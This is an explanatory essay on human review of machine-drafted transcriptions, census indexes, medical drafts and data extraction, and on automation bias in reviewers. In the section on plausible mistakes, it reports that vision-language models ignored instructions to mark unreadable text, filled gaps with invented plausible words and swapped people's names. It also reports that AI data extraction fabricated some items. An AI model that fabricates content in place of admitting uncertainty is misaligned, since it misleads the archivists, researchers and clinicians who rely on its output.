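Volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps with research, produced better transcriptions when they could see what others had typed. *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, by Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, compared two ways of transcribing letters from the Boston Public Library's anti-slavery collection. The experiment ran from January to September 2018. In the individual version, volunteers typed each line without seeing anyone else's attempt. In the collaborative version, they could click on a line, open a menu of earlier transcriptions, and submit one unchanged or edit it first. In both versions, a program lined up the volunteers' transcriptions and took the most common word at each position.

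An expert transcribed 19 pages for comparison. The collaborative result was closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the individual result was closer on four, and the two tied on one. The collaborative volunteers also did more work, submitting 9,976 completed sessions on a letter, while the individual group, which was about the same size, submitted 7,608. Zooniverse closed the individual version of the project soon afterwards.

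A program combined the versions and no person settled the differences, so this was not a test of double keying with arbitration. The program often failed on crowded pages. On one, it treated a block of small print as a single line and produced nonsense. A system fault left another page out of the individual version's results. But when Blickhan and colleagues repeated the comparison without the three most extreme pages, the collaborative version still did better.

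The two groups were not quite comparable either. The site divided registered volunteers between the two versions but showed only the individual version to visitors who had not logged in. If those visitors were less careful than the registered volunteers, they would have made the individual version look worse.

Another explanation is that people working alone left the hard parts out. On one letter with cramped handwriting, many of the individual volunteers did not attempt the bottom third of the page, and the site retired the page after 15 people had worked on it, with many lines still unsettled. Volunteers can stop partway through a page, unlike paid typists, who have to type every line. The collaborative volunteers could build on someone else's attempt at a word they might never have worked out alone. For material like this, the readings in an earlier transcription may help the next person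 more than anchoring hurts.

Agreement is harder to interpret, though, when volunteers can see earlier transcriptions. Zooniverse treated a line as finished when, on average, three people agreed on its words. Collaborative volunteers who opened the menu of earlier transcriptions submitted one unchanged about 80% of the time. Blickhan and colleagues take this to mean that the first transcriptions were good, and the comparison with the expert suggests that many of them were. But when two people accept a line that a third person typed, the site counts three votes for what may be one person's reading. This is weaker evidence than three people typing the same line separately.

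## What changed when machines began to write the first transcription?

The US National Archives released the 1950 census on 1 April 2022, and this time software made the first index. Ancestry, a genealogy company, ran handwriting recognition over the images and had an index of 151 million names in nine days, according to Akenhead's presentation *Handwriting Recognition Technology* (2023). FamilySearch's volunteers then checked it. FamilySearch's *Unlock the 1950 US Census* tells them to compare each handwritten name with the indexed name and edit the indexed name if the two don't match. Volunteers who are unsure can skip a name and leave it to someone else.

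For the 1940 census, volunteers typed the records themselves and arbitrators settled the differences, which took more than 163,000 people four months, according to FamilySearch's *1950 United States Census*. Reviewing just the names in the 1950 index took more than 185,000 people about three months. These figures don't include hours worked, so reviewing may have been much less work than typing, but it didn't finish much sooner.

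The public got a searchable index quickly because Ancestry stopped waiting for the volunteers. It had planned to release each state's index once it was complete. Instead, in early May, about five weeks after the images came out, it released the unreviewed index for almost the whole country, as Judy Russell reports in The Legal Genealogist's *The whole thing, AI-created*.

The census no longer got a second, separate reading. Ancestry's software misread Cottrell, the surname of Russell's Virginia relatives, as "Cattrell", and there was no second typist whose version could have exposed the mistake.

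The software also made mistakes that a typist would be unlikely to make. Akenhead's slides show a dash in place of a surname for a wife and a daughter, so the software had to take the name from elsewhere on the page. FamilySearch warns volunteers that the computer often gives everyone in a household the surname of its head. A lodger indexed under the landlord's surname looks like a relative until someone checks the image.

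### Seventy fields, then twelve

At first the volunteers reviewed 70 fields. In May 2022 FamilySearch cut this to 12, citing the accuracy of Ancestry's software, and said the other 58 would go through "an alternative method". The Family History Guide's *1950 U.S. Census and FamilySearch* (2022) reprints the announcement, which says the two organisations had looked at the review results so far but does not describe the method or give an error rate. Neither organisation appears to have published an error rate since.

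The method may have relied on the software's confidence scores. In January, Ancestry had described a mix of machine and human evaluation based on a "confidence score framework", in a statement quoted by Genea-Musings (2022). But the announcement does not connect that framework to the 58 fields.

If the review results measure how often volunteers changed a field, they are weak evidence of accuracy. Swedish verifiers removed only about a third of the wrong industry codes, so a count of their changes would have badly understated the error rate. A field that volunteers seldom change may be accurate, or its errors may be hard to see. Having people type a sample of these fields without seeing the software's reading would have shown which was true.

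Readers also can't infer much about the accuracy of the unreviewed fields from that of the reviewed ones. *The Catch 22 of AI Handwriting Recognition* (Genealogy's Star, 2025) makes this point about FamilySearch's later projects, where reviewers may check the names in a will but not the passage on who inherits.

### Three indexes of the same census

The National Archives made its own index of names with Amazon's Textract software. Before the launch, a National Archives manager called the software "about as good as the human eye", according to the agency. Textract read the names of Russell's parents, Hugo and Hazel Geissler, as "Hugar and Hegel Guisler", while Ancestry's software read them correctly.

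The archives called this index a first draft and invited the public to correct it. From 17 May 2022 the site showed people's transcriptions next to the machine's, according to Twelve Key's *1950 Census Website Improvement* (2022). Many of these correctors have an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they already know the name. Russell did not need to decipher the handwriting to know that her mother wasn't called Hegel. But people can only correct the entries they find, and the worst readings are the hardest to find by searching, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of the error rate.

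Another genealogy company, MyHeritage (2022), made a third index and announced in November that it had more than 150 million records from all the states and territories. The New York Genealogical and Biographical Society's *1950 Census Indexing Progress* recommends searching it for people who are hard to find, since a name garbled in one index may be right in another.

Comparing two such indexes would also give a minimum error rate, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree about what the page says. If they gave different ages for 6% of people, their error rates would add up to at least 6%, so at least one index would have the wrong age for 3% of people or more. The true rates could be much higher because both may make the same mistake. For example, the National Archives' software also read Cottrell as "Cattrell".

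*The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with two old directories of American physicians, which contain roughly 290,000 entries. A company had typed both directories twice. The best single machine method used commercial text recognition and a script that AI coding agents had written to sort the text into records. For the 1921 edition, it recovered 97.45% of the records in the typed version. Dahl and colleagues call this figure agreement rather than accuracy, because they don't know the typists' error rate and can't count entries that both the typists and the machine missed.

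Commercial text recognition and a language model together cost about €0.03 a page, against €14.70 for double typing. The €0.03 leaves out engineering and review, which may cost far more than the processing. Even so, a machine reading is now cheap enough to replace one of the two typists. An archive could have one person type a page without seeing the machine's text and then compare the two versions, but it would still have to pay for the typing.

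### When is correcting faster than typing?

Suppose typing a word takes *T* seconds, checking a word in a draft takes *V* seconds, and replacing a wrong one takes another *C* seconds. If a share *e* of the draft's words is wrong, correcting takes *V* + *eC* seconds per word. It is faster than typing as long as

*e* < (*T* − *V*) / *C*.

If checking a machine's draft takes 70% as long as typing the text from scratch, and replacing a word takes as long as typing one, correcting the draft saves no time once 30% of the words are wrong. In *The Neglected Role of GUI in Performance Evaluation of AI-Based Transcription Tools*, De Gregorio and Marcelli (2023) simulated a similar trade-off for old manuscripts and found that a slow interface can cancel the whole time saving, however accurate the software is.

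Experiments differ on how many errors a machine's draft can contain before it stops helping the transcriber. Gaur and colleagues paid online workers to transcribe speech and found that starting from the machine's text helped only if its word error rate was below 30%. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues also studied speech, in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, and found that typing from scratch was faster only when people would have had to retype more than about 67% of the words.

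Correcting even a poor draft was faster than typing from scratch when typing was unusually slow. In *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala*, Rijhwani, Rosenblum and colleagues (2023) tested nine people on nine printed pages in Kwak'wala, an endangered language of Canada's Pacific coast whose older spelling is full of accents and special characters. (OCR, or optical character recognition, software turns images of text into text.) Each person typed three pages from scratch and corrected machine drafts of the other six. Typing took about 62 minutes a page and correcting about 28. The weaker of the two OCR programs got about 38% of words wrong in the books used, but correcting its drafts still took only about half as long as typing.

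Rijhwani and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between pages typed from scratch and pages corrected from machine drafts. All but one of the 81 transcriptions differed by less than 1% of characters from those of the most experienced participant. But that participant had also worked from machine drafts on six of the nine pages. If they overlooked a mistake in a draft, the comparison would count anyone else who overlooked it as right and anyone who typed the word correctly as wrong. This favours the drafts, though with so few differences it can't have mattered much.

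In Sperber and colleagues' experiment, the software's drafts made the transcripts more accurate. Nine people transcribed short stretches of recorded talks that the speech software had found difficult. The software got 17.6% of the words wrong. People who corrected its text left 13.1% wrong, while people who typed from scratch got 21.2% wrong. Less skilled online workers made most of the errors in the typed versions. Correcting was about twice as fast as typing from scratch.

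However, the correctors removed only about a quarter of the software's errors on balance, and they missed more when the draft contained more. Highlighting the software's low-confidence words made little difference. Sperber and colleagues also had people retype every word while looking at the machine's text. This was slower than correcting the draft, but it gave better results once more than 20 to 30% of the draft's words were wrong. A draft may help a listener more than someone looking at a page, because spoken words are gone once the recording has played.

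Improving the drafts also saves less time as they get better, because someone still has to read them. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) reports that editors spent about 15% longer per word on machine transcripts than on transcripts typed by people. Even perfect machine transcripts would have cut the editors' time by only about 4%, because reading took far longer than fixing mistakes.

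This casts doubt on a more recent forecast. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) reports that experts took an average of 2 minutes 15 seconds to correct a page of older machine text. A newer system made 67.6% fewer word errors, and the paper projects that correction time will fall by the same proportion, to 44 seconds. Nobody timed the experts on the newer text. They would save less time than projected if they checked every word against the image, as they should, and finishing in 44 seconds might mean they had stopped reading closely.

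### Mistakes that look right

The 1950 index listed a family called Blacksnake as "Blackmalo", an example that the New York Genealogical and Biographical Society's *1950 Census Indexing* uses to recruit volunteers. "Blackmalo" looks wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the census page, but "Cattrell" could easily be somebody's name.

Plausible mistakes are a particular problem with the newer models that archives have begun to use. Cohen recalls that older handwriting software struggled to get eight words in ten right. Vision-language models, which generate text from an image, do much better, partly because they use the surrounding words to work out a doubtful one. But when they can't read something, they may write what would usually appear there. *CHURRO* (2025) describes a model that could not decipher an eighteenth-century Dutch letter and produced the Dutch for "This is a letter" instead.

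Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested vision-language models and older transcription software on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, which researchers use to identify victims. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong, against 5.74% for the best older system. But the vision-language models sometimes replaced one person's name with another's, usually where the original was easy to read, and added names to lists. Although instructed to mark unreadable text, most of them filled an unreadable patch with plausible words. Gardella and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own computers, so stronger commercial models may make these errors less often.

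A model can also introduce an error by correcting the original text. *The Transcription Quality Balancing Act* (Brumfield, 2021) shows a Missouri death certificate for Andrew "Issac" Hembree. Most transcription projects aim to copy the name exactly as written. If a model changes it to "Isaac", the result is wrong for their purposes but looks more correct than the original.

Archivists who work with these models find such errors hard to catch. The Library of Congress' *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?* warns that a model will insert words that could belong in a historical document instead of marking where it is unsure. FromThePage says the text has a "seductive plausibility" that can fool even experienced readers.

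These are reports from experience, and direct evidence is limited. Gardella and colleagues catalogued the models' errors but did not test whether reviewers would find them. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* classes eight of 22 errors in which one real word had replaced another as undetectable by a human proofreader, but that judgement is about the text, and someone reviewing a transcription also has the image. A volunteer who compares every letter with the handwriting should notice the "a" in "Cattrell" about as easily as the end of "Blackmalo". Plausible errors are harder to catch mainly for reviewers who read the text first and look at the image only when something seems odd. An experiment could measure the difference by planting both plausible and implausible errors.

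Even if reviewers miss far more of the plausible errors, the finished text may not be worse. Suppose an older program gets 8% of names wrong and reviewers miss 20% of those errors, while a newer model gets 2% wrong and reviewers miss 70%. Then 1.6% of names remain wrong with the older program and 1.4% with the newer one. But the newer model's errors would be harder to spot, since a searcher who finds a garbled name like "Blackmalo" knows to check the image, while one who finds another person's name may believe it.

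### What archives require now

Archives have not settled on a common rule. The Library of Congress lets its transcription volunteers paste in AI text, but asks them to consider whether they could tell if it was wrong. It also supports FixIt+, a site where volunteers correct AI transcripts of old public broadcasts (Breeden, 2026, *How the Library of Congress is using both AI and volunteers*). FromThePage (2026) runs AI on its platform only with a project's permission, and it flags and logs every use. Later readers can see from a log where a machine wrote the first version, but not how carefully anyone checked it.

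Some projects have decided against AI drafts. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives that uses error-ridden machine transcripts from 2018. The project tried newer models on handwritten documents and found their text fluent and broadly accurate, but less reliable on the names of people, places and organisations. The project kept the old transcripts because it would rather lose information than invent it.

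American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* reports that editors who publish the letters of historical figures are divided over using AI drafts. Few readers will look at the manuscripts, so the editors must proofread and correct a draft extensively before publishing it. Some projects still find the drafts a worthwhile starting point, while others, including the one editing the letters of Presidents Taylor and Fillmore, continue to employ historians and students to transcribe.

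## Does an AI draft raise or lower the number of errors in the final answer?

A reviewer can overlook half of the errors in a draft and still finish with fewer errors than someone who worked without one. The outcome depends on how often the draft is wrong and how often the person would have been wrong alone. If people working unaided get a share *u* of items wrong, a draft lowers the number of errors whenever the escape rate is below *u*:

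*e*·*m* + (1 − *e*)·*f* < *u*

Here *e* is the draft's error rate, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* the false correction rate. Solving for *e* gives a break-even rule:

*e* < (*u* − *f*) / (*m* − *f*)

This assumes *m* is larger than *f*, as it nearly always is. If people get 10% of items wrong alone, miss half of a draft's errors and spoil 1% of its correct entries, the limit on the draft's error rate is 9/49, or about 18%. A draft with errors in 15% of items would be less accurate than the people checking it, but only about 8% of items would be wrong after review.

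The limit falls quickly as reviewers miss more errors. With *u* at 10% and *f* at 1%, it works out as follows:

| Share of the draft's errors that reviewers miss | The draft helps if its error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% |

If reviewers catch almost none of a draft's errors, the draft has to be about as accurate as they are to avoid adding errors to the final answer. If they also change 10% of its correct entries to wrong ones, and would have got 10% wrong working alone, a draft that contains any errors can't reduce the total.

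Reviewing AI drafts and working alone can also lead to similar numbers of errors but different kinds. If a draft is wrong on 18% of 1,000 items, about 98 errors remain after review, compared with 100 when people work alone. But 90 of those 98 come from the draft and may be systematic. The break-even rule also counts every error equally, whether it is a misspelled street name or a missed cancer.

Using the rule requires measuring how well people do with a correct draft, with a wrong draft and with no draft. Many experiments don't test people without a draft, so they show how much worse people do with a wrong draft than with a correct one, but not whether people would do better without drafts.

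### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

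| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. But they saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment didn't measure *u*. If they could have rated 75% of such images correctly alone, the suggestions would have helped them as long as fewer than about 20% were wrong. On that assumption, the suggestions lowered their accuracy in the experiment, where 30% of the last 40 were wrong, but would raise it somewhat in a clinic where 5% were wrong.

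Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers the experiment's error rate far higher than that of systems in clinical use, but another of his examples is an exception. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a sepsis-warning model before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

Wrong suggestions don't mislead everyone. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimate was sound in one version of each case and misleading in the other, and each resident saw only one version of each case. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases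 with a sound estimate and 45.3% of cases with a misleading one. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3%.

Both versions described the same patient, so harder cases can't explain the drop. But about half of the estimates were wrong, the cases were text rather than images, and again nobody worked without an estimate. The advanced residents' confidence in the AI fell sharply when its estimate was wrong, but the misleading estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones, and the residents might have missed a smaller error.

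A few studies did include an unaided reading. In one that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share they missed was 29% unaided and 61% with AI. Roughly half of the misses with AI would probably have happened anyway, and anchoring accounts for the rest. The test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, so the result is a poor guide to how many cancers a screening programme would lose.

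Automation bias can also lead people to see something that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. False alarms were far more common in the study than a hospital would tolerate, and each group probably had only three readers.

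*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* found that eye doctors' accuracy did not change significantly from their earlier answers when they saw wrong results from a simulated AI. The study could have missed a modest effect, but together with the aneurysm result it suggests that specialists can sometimes disregard a bad suggestion when the material is familiar.

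### Drafted messages and medical advice

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, is closer to ordinary office work. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of them contained a serious error or omission. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these problems, and only one physician dealt with all four.

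Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. At least 65% missed each error. So for each faulty draft, at least 20% of the physicians edited the message but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't assume that a physician who edited a draft also caught its errors.

No group of physicians wrote replies from scratch, and anchoring probably explains some of the four errors better than others. One was a typo in a medicine's name, which hardly any physician writing alone would have made. Another draft gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a physician who didn't know the advice had changed might have written the same thing. A third described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged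 that error, but some of the other 15 might have missed the diagnosis without a draft too.

The researchers set the share of faulty drafts at 22%, and it is hard to say how close that is to the share in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots rarely used AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used, but a draft can need editing without being dangerous.

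Careful editing may also use up the time that a draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, in which researchers compared AI replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. If so, the physicians who save time are probably those who check least.

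The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly gave each physician either unaltered suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the suggestions. Those who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately.

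The comparison was randomised, so the planted errors almost certainly caused the difference. But the trial compared faulty advice with unaltered advice rather than with no advice. Few hospitals would keep a system that made a serious error in half its cases. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that does include an unaided baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only from 10% or less. The break-even rule assumes this pattern of a gain when the AI is right and a loss when it is wrong.

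Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. For about two-thirds of them, a specialist spent an average of 15 seconds reading an AI-written referral report just before the consultation. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the rest, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the AI wrote.

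Another possible explanation is that the AI usually suggested what a specialist would have written anyway, so copying would have left little trace. The AI's reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases, although many notes were blank on the point in question. The test checked for copying and did not count errors, so it doesn't show what the specialists did in the few cases where a report was wrong.

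### Trials that compare the final results

AI has helped in large trials of cancer screening, which measured its net effect at its natural error rate. MASAI, a Swedish trial reviewed by Sánchez, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

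The screening programme missed about 20% of cancers with AI and 26% without it. This is compatible with the eye-tracking study, in which readers did much worse on cancers that the AI had missed. Suppose readers find 90% of the cancers an AI marks and 39% of those it doesn't. They will find more than the 73.8% found without AI as long as the AI misses fewer than about 32% of cancers. Using the AI harms women whose cancers it misses, but more women benefit.

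AI also helped doctors in colonoscopy trials, where software marked possible growths on the screen. It raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another. In both kinds of screening, the AI points to a spot that a doctor can inspect immediately. A drafted diagnosis takes much more work to check, so these results may not apply to drafts.

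Using AI might also change how well people do without it. After four Polish centres introduced AI software, their doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4% in the three months before. Different patients or a seasonal change could explain the drop. But if regular use of AI weakens unaided skill, *u* will rise, and the AI will look more helpful partly because people make more errors without it.

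For open-ended diagnosis, the gains are smaller. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved performance on patient care tasks.

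The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial used a chatbot rather than reviewing a finished draft, so some may never have asked it the right question. Others may have seen a correct answer and rejected it. The trial measured the quality of the final answers and didn't record which of these happened. The model was right so often that wrong advice from it can't have been the main reason for the disappointing result.

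Medical students gained more from AI in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, where 185 of them ranked possible diagnoses before and after using it. Accuracy rose overall, improving for 65 students, falling for 26 and staying the same for 94. The weakest students gained most, as one would expect when *u* is high. But some of them would probably have improved on a second look without AI, and the study had no control group to measure how many.

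Reviews that pool such studies often compare people using AI with the AI alone, rather than with people working without it. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The physicians may still have done better than they would have without AI. For example, if a draft is wrong on 5% of items, and reviewers miss half of its errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct entries, about 7% of items end up wrong. That is worse than the draft but better than people who get 10% wrong on their own.

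### Draft radiology reports

In a small experiment, full draft reports clearly saved time, with no sign of extra errors. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two residents write up 20 chest CT scans. Each started from an AI draft for half the scans and from a standard template for the other half. The median time per report was 435 seconds with a draft and 573 seconds with a template. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with templates.

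Those averages come to about eight errors in 30 reports and eleven in 29, far too few to show which method is safer. The time saving also varied by reader. One reader's average fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015.

The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. If about 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, and only about eight significant errors of any kind remained, the readers must have corrected many of the planted ones, unless most were too minor to count as significant. But Acosta and colleagues give only the number of errors left in the finished reports, not how many planted errors the readers caught.

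GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the findings in the scans' original reports, so apart from the planted errors they were probably better than drafts from an AI that had to read the scans itself. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding, whether or not it was correct, which gave readers an obvious place to start checking.

The comparison group, in effect, also started from a draft. Its template described a healthy patient, with phrases such as "No pericardial effusion" already in place. A reader who overlooked fluid around the heart would leave that sentence in the report, just as a reviewer leaves in an error they miss in an AI draft. The AI draft may therefore have done well partly because the usual template is wrong about every sick patient. Four of the researchers, including the senior one, also work for a company that makes AI for radiology.

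Reviewers can remove most of the errors from some drafts. The review *For the record* reports that human checking of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This compares the drafts before and after checking, so it shows that checking helped but not whether typing the notes would have been more accurate.

### Copying data out of medical studies

The most realistic test of AI drafts comes from systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the studies on a medical question. Someone has to copy the relevant figures from each study into a table, which is called data extraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this in six reviews that were already under way. People did all the work in one, while in the other Anthropic's Claude extracted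 the data first and a person checked it.

The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies. The errors were the model's and the people's own, with none planted. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, breaks them down by type:

| Share of all items | AI draft checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in any way | 9.0% | 11.0% |
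| Missing data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The AI-assisted method left fewer errors overall. Major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion, were about equally common, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without. Fabricated data were rare with both methods but more common with AI, at roughly 75 items against 47, a difference that the lower error total could hide.

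The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although it took 25 minutes longer in one of the six reviews, on nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery. In a smaller study, *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction with human review was 22 minutes faster per study than human extraction. The two methods agreed on about 90% of items, but the people also made mistakes, so this figure does not measure accuracy.

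When the two methods disagreed, Gartlehner and colleagues' adjudicators checked the original publications without knowing which method had produced which data. As in double keying, an error that both methods made could go unnoticed, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher than 9% and 11%.

These figures count the errors that remained and don't show what share of Claude's errors people caught. Checking matters more when the extraction is less accurate. In an earlier test that Gartlehner describes, Claude got six of 160 items wrong, or just under 4%. If people working alone get 11% wrong, a draft that good would help even if reviewers caught none of its errors. A 2026 case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, found that about 27% of AI-extracted items were wrong, incomplete or missing. If reviewers introduced errors into 1% of the correct items,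 they would have to fix at least 62% of the faulty ones to match people working alone, which is more than the census verifiers managed.

Researchers were comparing ways to check extracted data long before language models could do the extracting. Gartlehner gives these ranges from earlier work:

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| One person extracts | 34–36% |
| One person extracts, a second checks | 16–24% |
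| Two people extract independently | 14–16% |

A second person who sees the first extraction removes a good part of the errors, and independent extraction does a little better still. The one direct comparison of the last two methods that Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found used 30 clinical trials. Extraction with a check produced about 22% more errors than independent extraction but took 49 minutes less. (Their text describes the 22% as a risk difference, which would mean percentage points, but their table calls it a relative difference, and only that fits the ranges above.)

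Comparing the 9.0% error rate for AI-assisted extraction with the older 14–16% does not show that a checked AI draft makes fewer errors than two independent people. The people-only method in the same study had an error rate of 11.0%, also below the older range, so the newer study probably counted errors more leniently or had easier data. Some older work counted errors very strictly. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30% for one person working alone, from a study that counted "any small discrepancy".

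Many of these errors made little difference to the final results. In the comparison of 30 trials, the researchers combined the extracted figures in six meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials into one estimate. In all six, neither method's results differed significantly from those based on the reference data. Mathes and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers could reserve independent extraction for the figures that decide a review's conclusions and use a method that takes less work for details such as the patients' characteristics.

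## Why do reviewers leave a draft's errors in place?

A reviewer may leave a wrong figure in a report for several reasons. Seeing the figure may shift the reviewer's judgement towards it. The reviewer may also feel that more checking isn't worth the effort, be looking at another part of the page, or trust whoever supplied the figure.

Each explanation predicts something different. If the figure itself causes the problem, reviewers should do badly even with a draft they know is worthless. If the cause is too little effort, they should miss more errors when correcting is tedious and fewer when errors have consequences for them. If the cause is too little attention, they should mostly miss errors that are rare or that nothing on the page points to. If the cause is their beliefs about the source, they should leave the same wrong answer in place more often when it is attributed to one source than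 to another.

### Anchoring or sensible trust?

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched the wheel, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it stopped at, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen, adjust towards what they believe, and stop adjusting too soon.

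Any influence the wheel had was a mistake, because it carried no information about the United Nations. An AI draft usually carries some information about the right answer, and the economist Jason Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that moving towards it is therefore a sensible use of evidence and not a bias.

Collins criticises a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class while looking at an AI's prediction. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples consistent with that figure. In the main task of one experiment, they reversed some of the predictions, so that only 58% were right. Collins thinks workers who followed the wrong predictions were responding reasonably to the evidence they had been given. In a second experiment, people who saw the AI's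 predictions did worse than people who didn't when the AI was wrong, but much better when it was right. Changes that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice.

A calculation supports his argument. Suppose each item has two possible answers, a reviewer working alone gets 80% right, the draft gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the draft is right about 83% of the time. A reviewer who knew this and couldn't recheck the item should accept the draft every time. The reviewer would then miss 100% of the draft's errors, but only 5% of the final answers would be wrong instead of 20%. A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove that the draft influenced the reviewer more than it should have.

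One way to separate the two explanations is to give reviewers a draft number and tell them truthfully that it is random. Sensible reviewers would ignore it, but reviewers influenced by the number itself would still move their answers towards it.

Another test is to change when reviewers see the draft. The draft contains the same information whether they see it before or after making their own attempt, so people who only weigh evidence should reach the same answer either way. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses research on software that marks possible lesions in medical images. People relied too much on the marks, especially when they saw them from the start rather than after making an initial decision. This suggests that people don't only weigh evidence, but they may be saving effort, since someone who sees the marks first can cut the search short.

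Researchers can also compare how far people move towards the AI's answer with how far a perfect reasoner would move. Two experiments made this comparison and found that people moved too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied radiologists, and *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied people checking facts online. According to an interview published by MIT, the fact-checkers moved too little mainly because they overrated their own information, not because they underrated the AI.

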